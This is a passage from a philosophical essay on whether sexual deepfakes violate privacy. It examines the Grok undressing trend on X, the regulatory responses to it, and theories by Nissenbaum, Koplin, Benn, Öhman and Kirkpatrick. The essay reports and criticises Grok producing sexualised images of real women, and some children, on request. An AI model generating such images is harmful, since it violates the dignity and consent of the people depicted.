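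It also explains little about Swift's case. Almost all the people who saw the images were strangers who will never work with her, and there is no reason to think her friends began to treat her differently. If the images would have wronged her even without changing any of her relationships, the reason must be something like de Ruiter's right, which does not depend on relationships.

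## Ordinary photographs made sexual: Grok on X

Cases began to surface in May 2025 of people using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into X, to undress women in pictures. By late December it had become a trend to reply to women's photographs with requests to Grok, typically ones like "Put her in a bikini." Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman and everyone else could see it. Some users asked for transparent clothes, sexual poses, or blood and bruises. They needed nothing secret to do this, only ordinary photos that people had posted online, as Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* points out.

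In ten minutes on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 attempts to have Grok put women in bikinis. An analysis reported by Bloomberg estimated that Grok made 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over 24 hours that week, 84 times the output of the five largest deepfake websites combined. Many of these pictures are at the edge of what counts as a sexual deepfake, because a woman in a bikini is neither naked nor in a sexual act. Users of Grok's separate website and app made images that were far more explicit. Some of the targets were children.

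On 9 January xAI stopped Grok's account from answering image requests from people who did not pay for X, though anyone could still use the site's editing button. On 14 January the company announced that X users could no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothes, but paying users still could, as could anyone on the website and app. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) shows that the problem continued five months after the promise.

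Readers of the thread could see the request above the picture, so the pictures didn't deceive them, unlike the video of Rana Ayyub, which deceived many people. Copies shared without the request might have deceived people. The woman had also often published the original photograph herself. If she has a privacy complaint, it has to hold despite both facts.

### What the authorities decided

By December 2026 the clearest decision had come from Canada. BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reported the finding of the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, on 11 June. According to *Grok, X et xAI épinglés au Canada pour des deepfakes sexualisés* (Junet, 2026), he faulted X and xAI for launching the tool without enough safeguards or an adequate assessment. The decision was based on data protection law, which governs what organisations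 may do with information about identifiable people. The Irish and British data protection authorities opened inquiries on the same basis in February.

Other authorities treated the matter as one of online safety. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January and published an update in October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, wrote on 3 December that the outcome would test the whole law. None of the three annual risk reports that X had filed under the Act assessed Grok.

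Paris prosecutors searched X's offices in February and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he did not attend. Irish police had 244 investigations open by early March, about half of them involving child abuse material. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored it within weeks.

In June the British MP Jess Asato sued Grok's maker for misuse of private information over fake sexualised images of her. If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to decide whether a false picture can count as private information, as Moosavian thinks it logically should.

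### The European ban

Since 2 December the European Union has also prohibited companies from selling, supplying or using certain AI systems. The ban covers systems that generate or alter, without consent, realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Prohibited AI Practices*). Fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, Euronews (2026) reported.

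The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the ban also covers a general system that was not built to make such images, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Grok fit that description fairly well in January.

However, the ban leaves out much of what happened on X. It doesn't cover realistic pictures of a partly nude person whose intimate parts do not show, so the typical request, for a bikini, falls outside it. It also seems to leave the users who typed these requests to the criminal law, because its rule on use applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of that word excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

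The preamble describes these images as sexual violence and abuse, and lists dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life among the rights at stake, but lawmakers did not base the ban on privacy. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the ban through parliament, gave a different reason in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, saying that the apps exist for "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, overwhelmingly women.

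### Whether a public photograph can carry a privacy claim

Someone could argue that Grok's users did not breach privacy, because privacy protects what is hidden and these photographs were not hidden. On this view, the woman gave up any claim to keep her picture to herself when she posted it.

Street photographers sometimes reason like this. Véliz (2018), in *In the Privacy of Our Streets*, quotes Nick Turpin, who thinks that whatever happens in a public place "should be a matter of public record", and that a couple who kiss in the street when they shouldn't be kissing run the risk of being photographed. Véliz replies with the case of a man hit by a car. Paramedics cut off his clothes in the street to treat him, and she finds it hard to believe that passers-by may therefore photograph him naked and injured, or publish the photographs. She adds that people often have less choice about being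 in public than it seems. For example, a couple may kiss in the street because they can't afford a room.

This is a good answer to Turpin, but it helps the women on X less. The injured man's body really was on show. Véliz holds that you keep your privacy with respect to someone as long as he has not learned your personal information or entered your "autotopos", her word for the bubble of space within which people normally expect others not to see, hear or touch them. Grok's users neither learned what these women looked like undressed nor saw them undressed.

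### What others can infer from public information

In *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2019), Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson argue that someone who makes information public can still have a privacy right over what others infer from it. Suppose a woman always has a glass of wine in the party pictures she posts, and then for two months she has sparkling water instead. A colleague works out that she is pregnant and tells the office. She chose to publish the pictures but not to tell anyone that she was pregnant, and it would be odd if publishing them meant giving up her privacy about the pregnancy.

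The right is more plausible as a right against people deliberately uncovering something or passing it on. It can't be a right against people drawing conclusions at all, because they can't help noticing things. Even this modest right means that a person who publishes something doesn't give up every claim connected with it.

Rumbold and Wilson's argument would settle the Grok case too if Grok had inferred what the women looked like undressed. An altered picture is partly an inference, because the software carries over the woman's build, skin colour and posture from the photograph. But she had already shown those. The software fills in the rest from patterns in pictures of other people, so the parts that look private are not based on any evidence about her. The argument therefore removes the excuse that the photograph was public, but it does not identify any private fact that the users extracted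 from it.

### Contextual integrity

In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its social setting, not on whether the information is public or private. To describe a flow, you have to say whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves, such as in confidence or for sale. A patient tells her doctor how much she drinks so that the doctor can treat her. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the same fact has reached the wrong person on the wrong terms.

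A flow of information that breaks the norms of its setting is presumed to breach privacy. The presumption can be overturned, because some old norms are bad, but defenders of the new practice must show that it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did.

Nissenbaum's account fits the photographs on X rather well. A woman who posts a picture from the beach lets strangers look at it, comment on it and pass it on, but that hardly includes letting a stranger give it to an image generator to see her undressed. On Nissenbaum's account, the breach occurs at that moment, whether or not anything in the finished picture is true. Data protection authorities can likewise ask whether xAI handled the photograph properly without deciding what a fake body reveals, because a photograph of an identifiable woman is information about her.

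Suppose the user had instead asked Grok to put the woman in a winter coat. He would have given the same photograph to the same system, also without asking her, and she would have been mildly annoyed at most. Nissenbaum could say that the norms for sharing photographs tolerate harmless jokes and forbid sexual uses, which is probably true. But since the information goes to the same place in both cases, the two requests then differ in what he makes out of the photograph.

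Norms can also change. If thousands of people an hour do this for long enough, users may come to expect it, as they have come to expect advertisements that follow them around the web. For Nissenbaum, a practice isn't justified just because it is common, since it can still fail to serve the setting's purposes. This one seems to fail badly. People use X to be seen and heard, and AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026) argues that images of this kind have a "silencing effect" on women that limits their part in democratic life.

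The control account also applies to the silencing effect. A woman who stops posting photographs because of what strangers do with them has lost some of her power to decide how she appears to other people. Marmor would describe this as a change to the environment she relied on. But the users changed what others could do with her pictures, while she still decided what she revealed. Her privacy is therefore intact on the disclosure reading of Marmor, which covers only true information. Only the appearance reading counts her loss as a loss of privacy, but that reading also counts many ordinary lies as breaches.

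### Koplin on the invented body

Julian Koplin, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia, denies that the finished picture violates anyone's privacy. The software had no access to the woman's body, so it made one up. A viewer can learn nothing about her from an invented body except what is true of people in general, such as that she has a body under her clothes.

Koplin (2025) claims in *Privacy, harm, and illusory genitals* that there can be no genuine violation if the event shown never occurred and a true picture of the person would differ significantly from the fabricated one. Presumably the second condition is there because a fabricated picture that matched the true one perfectly would start to look like exposure.

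However, if users have Grok undress two women and one happens to look very like her fake, Koplin's argument covers only the other woman, although the users did the same thing to both. Somebody would have to compare each fake with the woman's real body to find out which argument applied, so she could establish her complaint only by giving up more of her privacy.

### Guesses, inferences and leaks

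A better test is whether the picture would have been different if she had been different. Suppose a woman has a scar on her stomach that few people know about. A nurse who treated her tells her colleagues about it. That is a leak, and it depends on the fact, because without the scar the nurse would have had nothing to tell. One colleague remembers her long absence and a remark about hospital food, and concludes that she has had an operation and probably has a scar. His inference is less certain than the nurse's report, but it still depends on the facts, since without an operation there would have been no absence to explain. Another colleague says "I bet she has a scar" for no reason. He is right, but he would have said the same if she had no scar.

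The nurse plainly breaches her privacy. The colleague who works it out may too, if he spreads it, for the reason Rumbold and Wilson give. The one who guesses is rude, but nobody learns anything about her, even though his guess is true.

When Grok undresses a woman in a photograph, the body it draws under her clothes is a guess. It would have drawn the same stomach whether or not she had a scar there. This supports Koplin's conclusion and removes the awkward result, because any match with her real body is luck and viewers have no reason to think that the picture matches. If a former boyfriend says that the picture is remarkably accurate, he is the one who has revealed private information about her.

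The test could give a different answer for other software. Software that had many photographs of a woman in swimwear, or that used details of a photograph too faint for the eye to see, could produce a body that did depend on hers. It would be using public pictures to infer something she had kept private, and she would have the complaint that Rumbold and Wilson describe. Current software differs from this in degree, and the gap will presumably narrow as software improves.

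A defender of the privacy view might object that privacy can be breached even when the viewer learns nothing, as in Munch's example of someone who spies on a person in the shower whose body he has already seen. But that spy sees the person's actual body, while the people on X saw a woman's face, which she had shown them, attached to a body that wasn't hers.

How seriously a guess wrongs someone doesn't seem to depend on how much it reveals about them. If the colleagues pinned up a detailed drawing of how they imagined the woman naked, they would wrong her far more seriously than the colleague who bet on the scar, but they would be no better informed. So we can accept that the picture is a guess without thinking it is harmless.

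### What Koplin thinks is wrong

Being shown in AI pornography often causes severe emotional, psychological and reputational damage, which Koplin considers reason enough for the state to intervene. In *Why deepfake porn harms victims even though it's not really them*, Koplin and Bhatia also mention people's wider interest in how others depict and see them. A vivid picture can distort a viewer's idea of a woman more than a private fantasy would. Fisher (2026), writing about Grok in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, likewise argues that such images cause severe distress even when viewers know they are fake.

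Distress cannot explain what is wrong with colleagues passing around a fake of a woman who never finds out. Her interest in how others see her can explain it, at least if the fake affects how they see her. But this is very close to the interest that the appearance reading of Marmor protects. Koplin and someone who holds that reading would agree about almost every case, but disagree about whether to call the interest "privacy".

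Koplin thinks the name matters in practice. Australia recently made it a federal crime to transmit sexual material, real or fabricated, without the consent of the person shown. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act treats the two kinds separately. Koplin suspects that a fake does more damage when the victim or others feel it has exposed something real, and that a law with a single offence for both kinds encourages that feeling.

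This argument has some merit, because telling a woman that her privacy has been violated does imply that people now know something about her. But few people know how their criminal code classifies offences, so the classification probably has little effect, and Koplin suggests the effect only as a plausible guess. Koplin's proposal also gives up an advantage of a single offence, under which a prosecutor need not prove whether the picture is real or fake, and so the victim need not discuss her body in court.

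*Body Doubles*, an essay in the magazine Real Life, raises a more basic objection to arguments about information. It argues that people treat intimate images as "inert documentation" of a body, while those pictured experience the images as part of themselves. De Ruiter makes a similar point about faces and voices. If this is correct, Koplin has shown that the picture carries no private information but has explained little about why a woman objects to it.

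### Benn's consent account

Benn thinks these images only simulate a breach of privacy, and she looks for the wrong in the act of making them.

1. Doing something sexual and making a picture of it are separate acts, so consent to one is not consent to the other.
2. An image can be *of* you by likeness, because people can identify you in it, or by *material connection*, because it comes from a photograph and the photograph is a trace of you.
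3. Both connections can survive when someone alters the photograph.
4. An ordinary image can become pornography when someone changes its content or the setting in which it appears.
5. Making pornography of someone requires that person's consent, so turning an ordinary image of her into pornography requires fresh consent, even if the original was public.

Step 1 is easiest to see with hidden cameras. When somebody secretly films a couple having sex in a rented flat, the couple hasn't consented to the recording, even if nothing is wrong with the sex itself.

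For step 2, Benn borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Putnam denies that the ant, which has never seen Churchill, has drawn him, so likeness may not be enough without some further link. Likeness isn't always necessary either, since a blurred photograph of your feet is a photograph of you, though you might not recognise them. Susan Sontag remarked that people would rather have a faded photograph of Shakespeare than another splendid Holbein, which suggests that they value the physical trace of a person as well as the resemblance.

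In support of step 3, Benn points out that photographers have always altered their work. Victorian portrait studios removed freckles and slimmed waists, and a phone can now apply a filter before it takes the picture, so no unaltered original exists. Putting a filter on a pornographic photograph of someone obviously does not remove the need for her consent.

Step 4 relies on Michael Rea's definition of pornography. He counts something as pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of the audience for which it was produced will use it or treat it as pornography. This explains how a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe could be pornography in *Hustler* and not in *Life*. Benn applies the idea to a picture of a woman in a bikini that someone else posts on a hard-core website. The woman has a new complaint, even though the picture is unchanged and nothing false has been added.

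That example is the best support for the account. The woman had already shown everything in the picture, so the case involves no secret and no guess. Someone who thinks public photographs are free for any use has to say she has nothing to object to, which is very hard to accept.

The EU ban has much the same structure. It requires freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent to "that generation or manipulation", so posting the original photograph is not enough. But the ban covers only images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, whereas Benn's account can also cover images of someone in a bikini.

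### Objections to Benn

Benn considers the objection that users may have already consented by accepting a website's terms, which often let the company do more or less what it likes with their pictures. This objection applies directly to X. She replies that clicking "accept" is barely consent, since hardly anyone understands the terms and many people can't realistically refuse a service they depend on. She also thinks that sexual consent has special features. If you are unconscious, a person you have nominated can agree to surgery for you, but nobody can agree to sex for you, or to pornography of you. So you plausibly can't give blanket consent to sexual images either.

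A second objection to Benn's account is that it makes sexual deepfakes of children and of adults wrong in the same way. She answers that children, unlike adults, can never consent, so making such an image always wrongs the child. We may also have special duties to children, which make the lack of consent worse than it is for adults.

Material connection is harder to defend. A photographer is as much a cause of the picture as the person in it, but we don't say that the picture is of the photographer. Benn also imagines someone who leaves a handprint in wet paint on a fence, and a fence owner who then uses the handprint in a pornographic image. She admits that there is no clear answer to whether the owner needs that person's consent, and suggests that our claim grows stronger as the image resembles us more. She adds that people can reasonably be horrified at what others do with their traces,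 as you would be if a racist organisation adopted your handprint as its symbol. But someone can be horrified at a use without having a right to refuse it.

The same problem arises for the photographs that companies use to train image generators. If the connection never broke, anyone whose picture was in the training data could object to any pornography the system produced, including images of people who look nothing like them. Benn accepts that the connection must end somewhere, and that a single pixel used for a skin tone is probably too little to preserve it, but she leaves the question of where it ends for later work. This matters little for Grok, where the user supplied a photograph of the woman and got back a picture that people could identify as her.

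Two further doubts do affect Grok. Benn says that photographs and altered images shade into each other, but this doesn't show that the clear cases are alike, any more than the lack of a sharp line between stubble and a beard shows that nobody has a beard. A sceptic can say that a camera captured something of the couple in the rented flat, while Grok captured nothing of the woman beyond what she had posted. To answer this, Benn has to rely on step 5, that making pornography of a person requires her consent. Most people will accept this, but it is close to what Benn set out to explain, and it leaves open why a sexual picture needs consent when a picture in a winter coat doesn't.

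The other doubt is about pictures made to humiliate. Many users were performing for an audience, and a picture of a woman in a bikini with bruises drawn on her may be meant for that audience to jeer at. It is then unclear whether the picture is pornography on Rea's definition, and if it isn't, Benn's requirement of consent does not obviously apply. Yet the woman's complaint seems just as strong. Benn expects her argument to extend to other uses that require consent, such as putting someone's face in an advertisement, and a picture made for public humiliation is a good candidate. But the argument from pornography would not explain the woman's complaint.

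Benn also holds that losing some privacy is a violation only when you have not agreed to it. Her account therefore keeps one attraction of the control account, that it leaves the decision to the woman. It does not depend on what others learn from the image or how they treat her afterwards. On Benn's account, the user who asks Grok for the picture wrongs her by having it made, even if he asks in a private chat and deletes the result before anyone else sees it.

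## A fake kept private: Öhman's thought experiment

In 2020 Carl Öhman, who works on the ethics of technology, described a case in which A posts pictures and videos of herself online, and B uses them to make a sexual deepfake of her with a machine-learning program. Nobody but B, not even A, can ever see the fake or learn that it exists, so she can't lose a job, a friend or sleep over it. Öhman thinks most people would still say that B did something wrong.

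Now suppose that B only looks at the pictures and imagines the same scene. Most people consider sexual fantasies about real people normal and don't think anyone needs permission to have them. Yet the fantasy and the fake have the same content, only B sees either one, and neither affects A. Öhman therefore has three plausible claims that can't all be true: making the fake is wrong, having the fantasy isn't, and there is no morally relevant difference between them.

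Öhman called this puzzle the "pervert's dilemma". The philosopher John Danaher dislikes the name because the puzzle arises for anybody who has ordinary sexual fantasies and doesn't think they are wrong (*Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies*, Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020).

Öhman did not test his claim about what most people think, but there is some evidence for it. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) surveyed 315 Americans, who each read three short scenarios in which a partner or a stranger used AI to make a video of the respondent, who did not know it existed. Respondents strongly opposed making such videos, especially sexual ones, and opposed sharing them even more. The scenarios match Öhman's first condition but not his second, because the maker could still share the video later. Some of the opposition may therefore have come from fear of a leak. Brigham and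 colleagues also describe earlier work by Fido and colleagues, whose participants judged making a sexual deepfake for one's own gratification less harmful and less criminal than sharing it.

### Nothing for the control account to describe

Step 3 of the control argument is about publishing, and B publishes nothing. Only B sees the fake, and he can't be mistaken about it because he made it. So nobody learns anything true about A or comes to believe anything false about her, and her sister, employer and friends treat her exactly as they did before. For the Taylor Swift images, a defender of the account might replace "what others can learn about us" with "how others can see us shown", but that doesn't help much here either, because B is the only person who sees A shown this way.

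Kirkpatrick draws the same conclusion and then considers whether B has committed some other privacy wrong. American lawyers commonly use a list of four that William Prosser published in 1960. B has not intruded on A's private affairs, since she posted the pictures herself. B has not publicised embarrassing facts about her or put her before the public in a false light, since nobody else sees the fake. The fourth wrong is using someone's name or likeness for one's own advantage. Kirkpatrick doubts that it applies, because many people make deepfakes to intimidate or amuse.

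That doubt seems misplaced for B, who gets sexual pleasure from A's face and could reasonably count that as an advantage. But this doesn't support the control account. A company that puts a film star's face on a cereal box without her permission takes advantage of her likeness without revealing anything about her, so this kind of wrong doesn't depend on what other people find out.

Story and Jenkins acknowledge the same gap in their theory. They find private fakes worrying, but write that it is "not obvious" that someone who keeps one for himself "does anything inherently wrong". Story describes the theory's right against tampering as one that people violate by disseminating deepfakes, and B hasn't disseminated anything.

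### The risk of a leak

One response to the puzzle is to deny that private fakes are ever really private. Danaher points out that any deepfake someone makes is a file that its maker can share and use as a weapon. Story and Jenkins say that perfect security would take something like an offline computer in a bunker on an island, and that the apps people use probably have a "share" button. Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* likewise argues that much of the difference between a fake and a fantasy is that the fake is public or could become public.

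This case fits the control account fairly well. As long as B has the file, what A's colleagues might see of her depends on his goodwill, his password and whether he wipes his old laptop before selling it. She has lost some control even if he never publishes it, much as a motel guest has when there is an idle camera above the bed.

The problem with this view is that the wrong then depends on how B handles the file. A man who encrypts it wrongs A less than one who leaves it on a shared computer, and a man who deletes it after a minute hardly wrongs her at all. That is sensible as a measure of risk, but many people would object to the careful man too, for reasons other than the risk of a leak. Öhman stipulates that his case involves no risk, to see whether any objection remains.

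Danaher says that he might find the fake less troubling if the risk went away, and that arguing about a technology that doesn't exist has little practical use. He is probably right as far as legislators are concerned. The case is still useful for understanding why making sexual deepfakes is wrong, because an act that is wrong only because of the risk is different from one that would be wrong without it.

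### A change in how B treats A

Suppose A and B work together. After a month of watching the fake, B might find it hard to listen to what A says in meetings. The control account would then apply to their relationship, because B's dealings with A have changed and she had no say in it.

But Story and Jenkins faced the same worry about the right they proposed, and they allowed that daydreaming could change B too. If that change is what wrongs A, then fantasies also wrong people. A defender of the control account who accepts this solves the puzzle by giving up the claim that most people are surest of, that private fantasies are permissible. He also has to say that A's control over her relationships includes control over B's thoughts, even though B has learned nothing about her. Rachels and Marmor claimed far less control than that.

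The explanation also fails when B is a stranger. Kirkpatrick considers a version in which A and B never meet, and another in which a program picks A's photographs by lottery from a public collection. In the lottery version, B never knows whom he has faked, so he can't treat her differently. Kirkpatrick agrees that seeing someone as a sexual object often wrongs her, but denies that it *harms* A in these cases, because her life goes no worse.

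### Whether the intuition is mistaken

Arnet (2024), in *Deepfake Porn and the Pervert's Dilemma*, sets out an argument, based on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that B may have done nothing wrong. On this principle, society should generally restrict what people do only when it harms others, so B may make what he likes if nobody gets hurt. Arnet adds that this defence works only if the images stay contained, and that a "pinky-promise" from users is not enough to contain them.

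But Mill's principle is about what society should restrict, and many acts are wrong even though no law should forbid them, such as cheating your grandmother at cards. To get from "nobody should stop B" to "B did nothing wrong", we would have to assume that wronging someone always harms her, which the harmless trespasser already disproves. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, gives the far graver example of a rapist whose drugged victim never finds out, and infers that a deepfake could also be wrong without being harmful.

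The example shows that this is possible, but not that B's fake is such a case. Kirkpatrick, who uses the same comparison, points out that almost everyone agrees about the rape, while opinions about a private deepfake are less firm. B also did something only to a file, not to the victim's body as the rapist did. Kirkpatrick acknowledges an "intuition stalemate" and offers his theory to people who already think that B wrongs A.

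A sceptic can also explain why people have the intuition. Nobody has ever come across a file that can't leak, so when Öhman tells readers to imagine one, they may accept the condition but still react as if the file could leak, much as people tremble on a glass walkway they know is safe. The survey answers are consistent with that explanation.

This suspicion is reasonable, but it has a consequence that may be hard to accept. Suppose B makes a fake of every woman in his office, one each evening, and keeps them all private under Öhman's conditions. The sceptic has to say that none of the women has any complaint against him. Some people will accept that. They can point out that a man who spent his evenings fantasising about each colleague in turn would also seem creepy, and that finding someone creepy is not the same as having a complaint against him.

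### What separates a fake from a fantasy

People who want to condemn the fake but allow the fantasy need a difference between them. Kirkpatrick proposes that a fantasy isn't a *use* of someone's image in the sense that matters, even when B looks at a yearbook photograph to help it along. People cannot regulate thoughts among themselves by shared rules. A deepfake is different because B has manipulated A's picture and produced an object outside his head.

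It is unclear why that should matter if nobody else can ever come across the object. A pencil drawing exists outside B's head too, and Kirkpatrick doesn't object to artists who depict people without asking. His reason is that a drawing comes from the artist's skill and interprets the person, while a deepfake program processes the person's actual features. So his objection ultimately depends on how the object was made. But suppose a gifted painter works from the photographs A posted to make a sexual picture of her that looks just like a photograph, then locks it in a vault. Probably few of the people who condemn B would excuse the painter.

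Kirkpatrick also argues that making the fake expresses an attitude of domination, as if B were declaring that A's likeness is his to rearrange. This fairly describes some people who make deepfakes. But B doesn't declare this to anyone, and a fantasy can involve the same attitude.

### Öhman's answer: the subordination of women

Öhman thinks the puzzle arises because it describes the people involved as A and B. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that we can describe anything at different "levels of abstraction", each of which keeps some features and leaves out others. Danaher gives the example of Dave and Emma, whom we can describe as two human beings or as members of the same family. The first description leaves out duties they have to each other as relatives.

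We can see what is wrong in Öhman's case if we describe it as a man making pornography of a woman in a society where men do this to women in large numbers. His act is then part of a practice that reduces women to sexual objects, and this can be so even if no single video affects the woman it shows. We miss the wrong if we describe the case only as something one person does with another person's pictures. The objection doesn't apply to fantasy, because Öhman considers it a common part of human life and not part of any such system. For now it doesn't apply to private drawings either, because he knows of no widespread practice of using them to oppress women, though he allows that there could be one.

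A secret act can get its meaning from what happens outside it. If a man alone in a soundproof room shouts racist abuse at a photograph of his neighbour, we find this uglier than shouting nonsense at it because of the history of the racist words. Mahr, like Öhman, treats sexual deepfakes as a mechanism of gendered power.

Kirkpatrick objects that most people would still think B had wronged A if A were a rich, white, heterosexual Western man. If so, gender oppression can't be the only thing that makes the fake wrong. Räsänen similarly objects that explanations based on inequality seem to imply that it is wrong to make sexual deepfakes of women but not of men. Öhman says that a male politician and a famous actress both have an interest in nobody making the film, but he thinks these interests "differ in legitimacy". The participants in Fido's study who judged deepfakes of male celebrities less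 harmful may have had a similar view.

So Öhman could reply that the man has a complaint for some other reason, and that the actress has that complaint and a further one. This is probably the best version of his view, and Kirkpatrick accepts that subordination explains why the wrong is often so severe. But the thought experiment was supposed to help us find that other reason.

Danaher objects that whether deepfakes help to keep women down depends on how people share them and use them as weapons, and nobody can share the one in Öhman's thought experiment. He also thinks Öhman has in effect repeated a familiar feminist criticism of all pornography. Anyone who relies on that criticism has to explain away pornography that seems to hurt nobody, including the kind some feminists make, and may have to condemn the private drawings after all.

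Another difficulty is explaining whom B wrongs. If the fake is wrong because of its part in the subordination of women, then every woman has the same complaint against B as A does, including a woman in another country whose face B has never seen. That seems false, because B used A's face.

### Rini and Cohen on virtual domination

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, also start from feminist criticism of pornography, but on their account A herself has grounds for complaint. They call the wrong *virtual domination*, in which someone invades a person's autonomy by representing her in fabricated sexual encounters to which she did not consent. They describe it as an extreme form of sexual objectification aimed at specific women.

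Rini and Cohen draw their evidence from the early Reddit forums, where users casually ordered videos of particular actresses performing particular acts. Many of these videos joined one woman's face to another's body, which the journalist Samantha Cole called "frankenporn". Because the resulting figure is neither woman, it has no will of its own and appears to want whatever its maker wants it to want. Yet viewers asked for celebrities, former girlfriends and acquaintances by name, rather than treating the figure as a made-up character. Rini and Cohen think this apparent need to see a *specific* woman do as she is told supports the claim that, for some men, sexual domination is as much about power as about physical gratification.

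This avoids one of Danaher's objections to Öhman. Feminists disagree about whether pornography can be good for women, partly because some performers choose to make it, but Rini and Cohen can say that nobody shown in these videos chose to appear in them. Their definition could also cover a man in A's place, although their argument is about women.

The account is harder to apply to the sealed file. Rini and Cohen discuss videos that were made to order and passed around in communities, and they quote Andrea Dworkin's definition of objectification, on which it happens "through social means". B shares his fake with no one. It is also odd to say that he dominates A when he can't affect her in any way. He has complete power over a picture of her, but he would have the same power over an imaginary A in a fantasy. Rini and Cohen do speak of men who need to "externalize" a fantasy, but Öhman was asking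 whether externalizing it makes a moral difference.

### A limit with a price

None of these rivals explains the private case without difficulty, so the problem is not unique to the control account. That account's conclusion is about publishing, and Rachels claimed only to have found one important reason for valuing privacy. The control account isn't refuted by failing to explain the private case.

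The control account helps explain why the survey respondents opposed sharing a fake even more than making one. If Öhman's guarantee failed and the video reached A's office, her situation would get much worse in the way the account describes.

The control account can admit this limit, but then it also explains less about published fakes, since someone had to make each of them first. If B wrongs A just by making a fake, then a woman whose tormentor makes and publishes one was already wronged before anyone else saw it, and the control account explains only the rest of her complaint. Its defenders can avoid this by saying, as Story and Jenkins are inclined to, that making the fake is not wrong in itself. But then they have to say the same of a man who makes a fake of every woman in his office and shows them to no one.

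This matters little in a case like Rana Ayyub's, where publication did most of the damage. It matters more in Taylor Swift's case, where her relationships probably didn't change, because any reason why B wrongs A in secret would also apply to the people who made her images.

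## A copy of a film already public: the performer's deepfake

Kirkpatrick brings two cases against the control account, and Öhman's private file is one of them. In the other, a pornographic performer has agreed to the release of a scene, and the film is widely available. Somebody hires a body double to re-enact the scene frame by frame, then uses deep learning to put the performer's face on the double, so that nobody could tell the copy from the original. Anyone can watch the fake, but it shows nothing they couldn't already see in the original. Kirkpatrick holds that the copier wrongs the performer.

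On the control account, she doesn't seem to have any complaint. The copy shows how she looked and what she did in a scene she chose to make public. People who watch it form the same true beliefs about her body and behaviour as people who watch the original. So step 3 of the control argument looks false on either reading of "learn". Kirkpatrick makes a similar point against Story and Jenkins. The copy doesn't tamper with who people take the performer to be, because she really is a performer who did that scene.

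Grok's pictures were guesses, but the copy has to match the performer's real body. If she had a scar on her stomach, the copier would have to paint one on the double. The copy therefore carries information about her body, but she had already made that information public.

Lawyers have long thought that a claim to privacy ends at about the point where a person makes something public. Warren and Brandeis (1890), in *The Right to Privacy*, the article that made the case for such a right in American law, wrote that it "ceases upon the publication of the facts by the individual". The US TAKE IT DOWN Act has an exclusion for what people have voluntarily exposed in public. In *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights*, Sturino finds it plausible that using a likeness someone has already made public takes no privacy from her. He adds that a maker of deepfakes could claim to respect Warren and Brandeis's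 right "to be let alone", since the maker never goes near the person shown.

### The forged cheque

Kirkpatrick defends his verdict with an analogy. A owes B £50 and means to pay. Before she can, B steals her chequebook, forges her signature on a cheque to himself for £50, and cashes it. A ends up no poorer than if she had paid him herself, but B has still wronged her. Kirkpatrick thinks B would have wronged her even if he had died on the way to the bank.

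Kirkpatrick argues that B took over A's standing to be the source of the payment. Signing a cheque is how A pays, so when B signs for her he uses a power that belongs only to her. The copier has likewise "forged" a performance. Kirkpatrick therefore distinguishes the *content* of a representation, which is what it shows, from its *provenance*, which is where it came from and on whose authority. An account based only on who can see what about whom will leave out wrongs of provenance.

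The analogy does show that accuracy is no excuse. But B also stole a chequebook, deceived a bank and moved A's money, and we have to remove those features to see what is left. If he prints his own blank cheques instead of stealing hers, he still wrongs her. If he never cashes the cheque, he still meant to pass it off as hers. But if he writes "imitation" across it before he signs, then hangs it on his wall, he is doing roughly what people do when they practise a friend's signature on the back of an envelope, and it's hard to find much wrong with that.

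Kirkpatrick replies that a forged signature wrongs its owner even if the bank recognises it as a fake, and that admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible. Both claims are plausible when the forger meant the forgery to pass as genuine, but someone who labels his film as a re-creation from the start doesn't mean it to pass as genuine. Kirkpatrick objects to both labelled and unlabelled copies, but the analogy supports his objection to unlabelled ones much better.

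### Bare wronging and authority interests

According to Kirkpatrick's Authority Interest View, deepfakes are wrong in part when they violate a person's interest in having authority over who does what with her image, likeness and other identifying features. He takes the idea of an authority interest from Owens.

Most of the things we have an interest in, such as health and friendship, are good for us whatever rights we have. Authority interests concern rights and duties themselves. If I promise not to photograph you, photographing you becomes a wrong against you, and only you can release me. Philosophers from Hume to Scanlon have supposed that we value promises because they help us control or predict what other people do. In *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), Owens argues that we also value, for its own sake, the power to settle who owes what to whom and whether an act wrongs us.

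This explains wrongs that do no damage. Kirkpatrick borrows Philippa Foot's case of someone who promises not to photograph a person and then secretly does. Nobody finds out and nothing bad follows, but the promise-breaker has still wronged that person. In Arthur Ripstein's version of the harmless trespasser case, a man naps in your bed in a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas and leaves everything clean, but he has overridden your say over who sleeps there.

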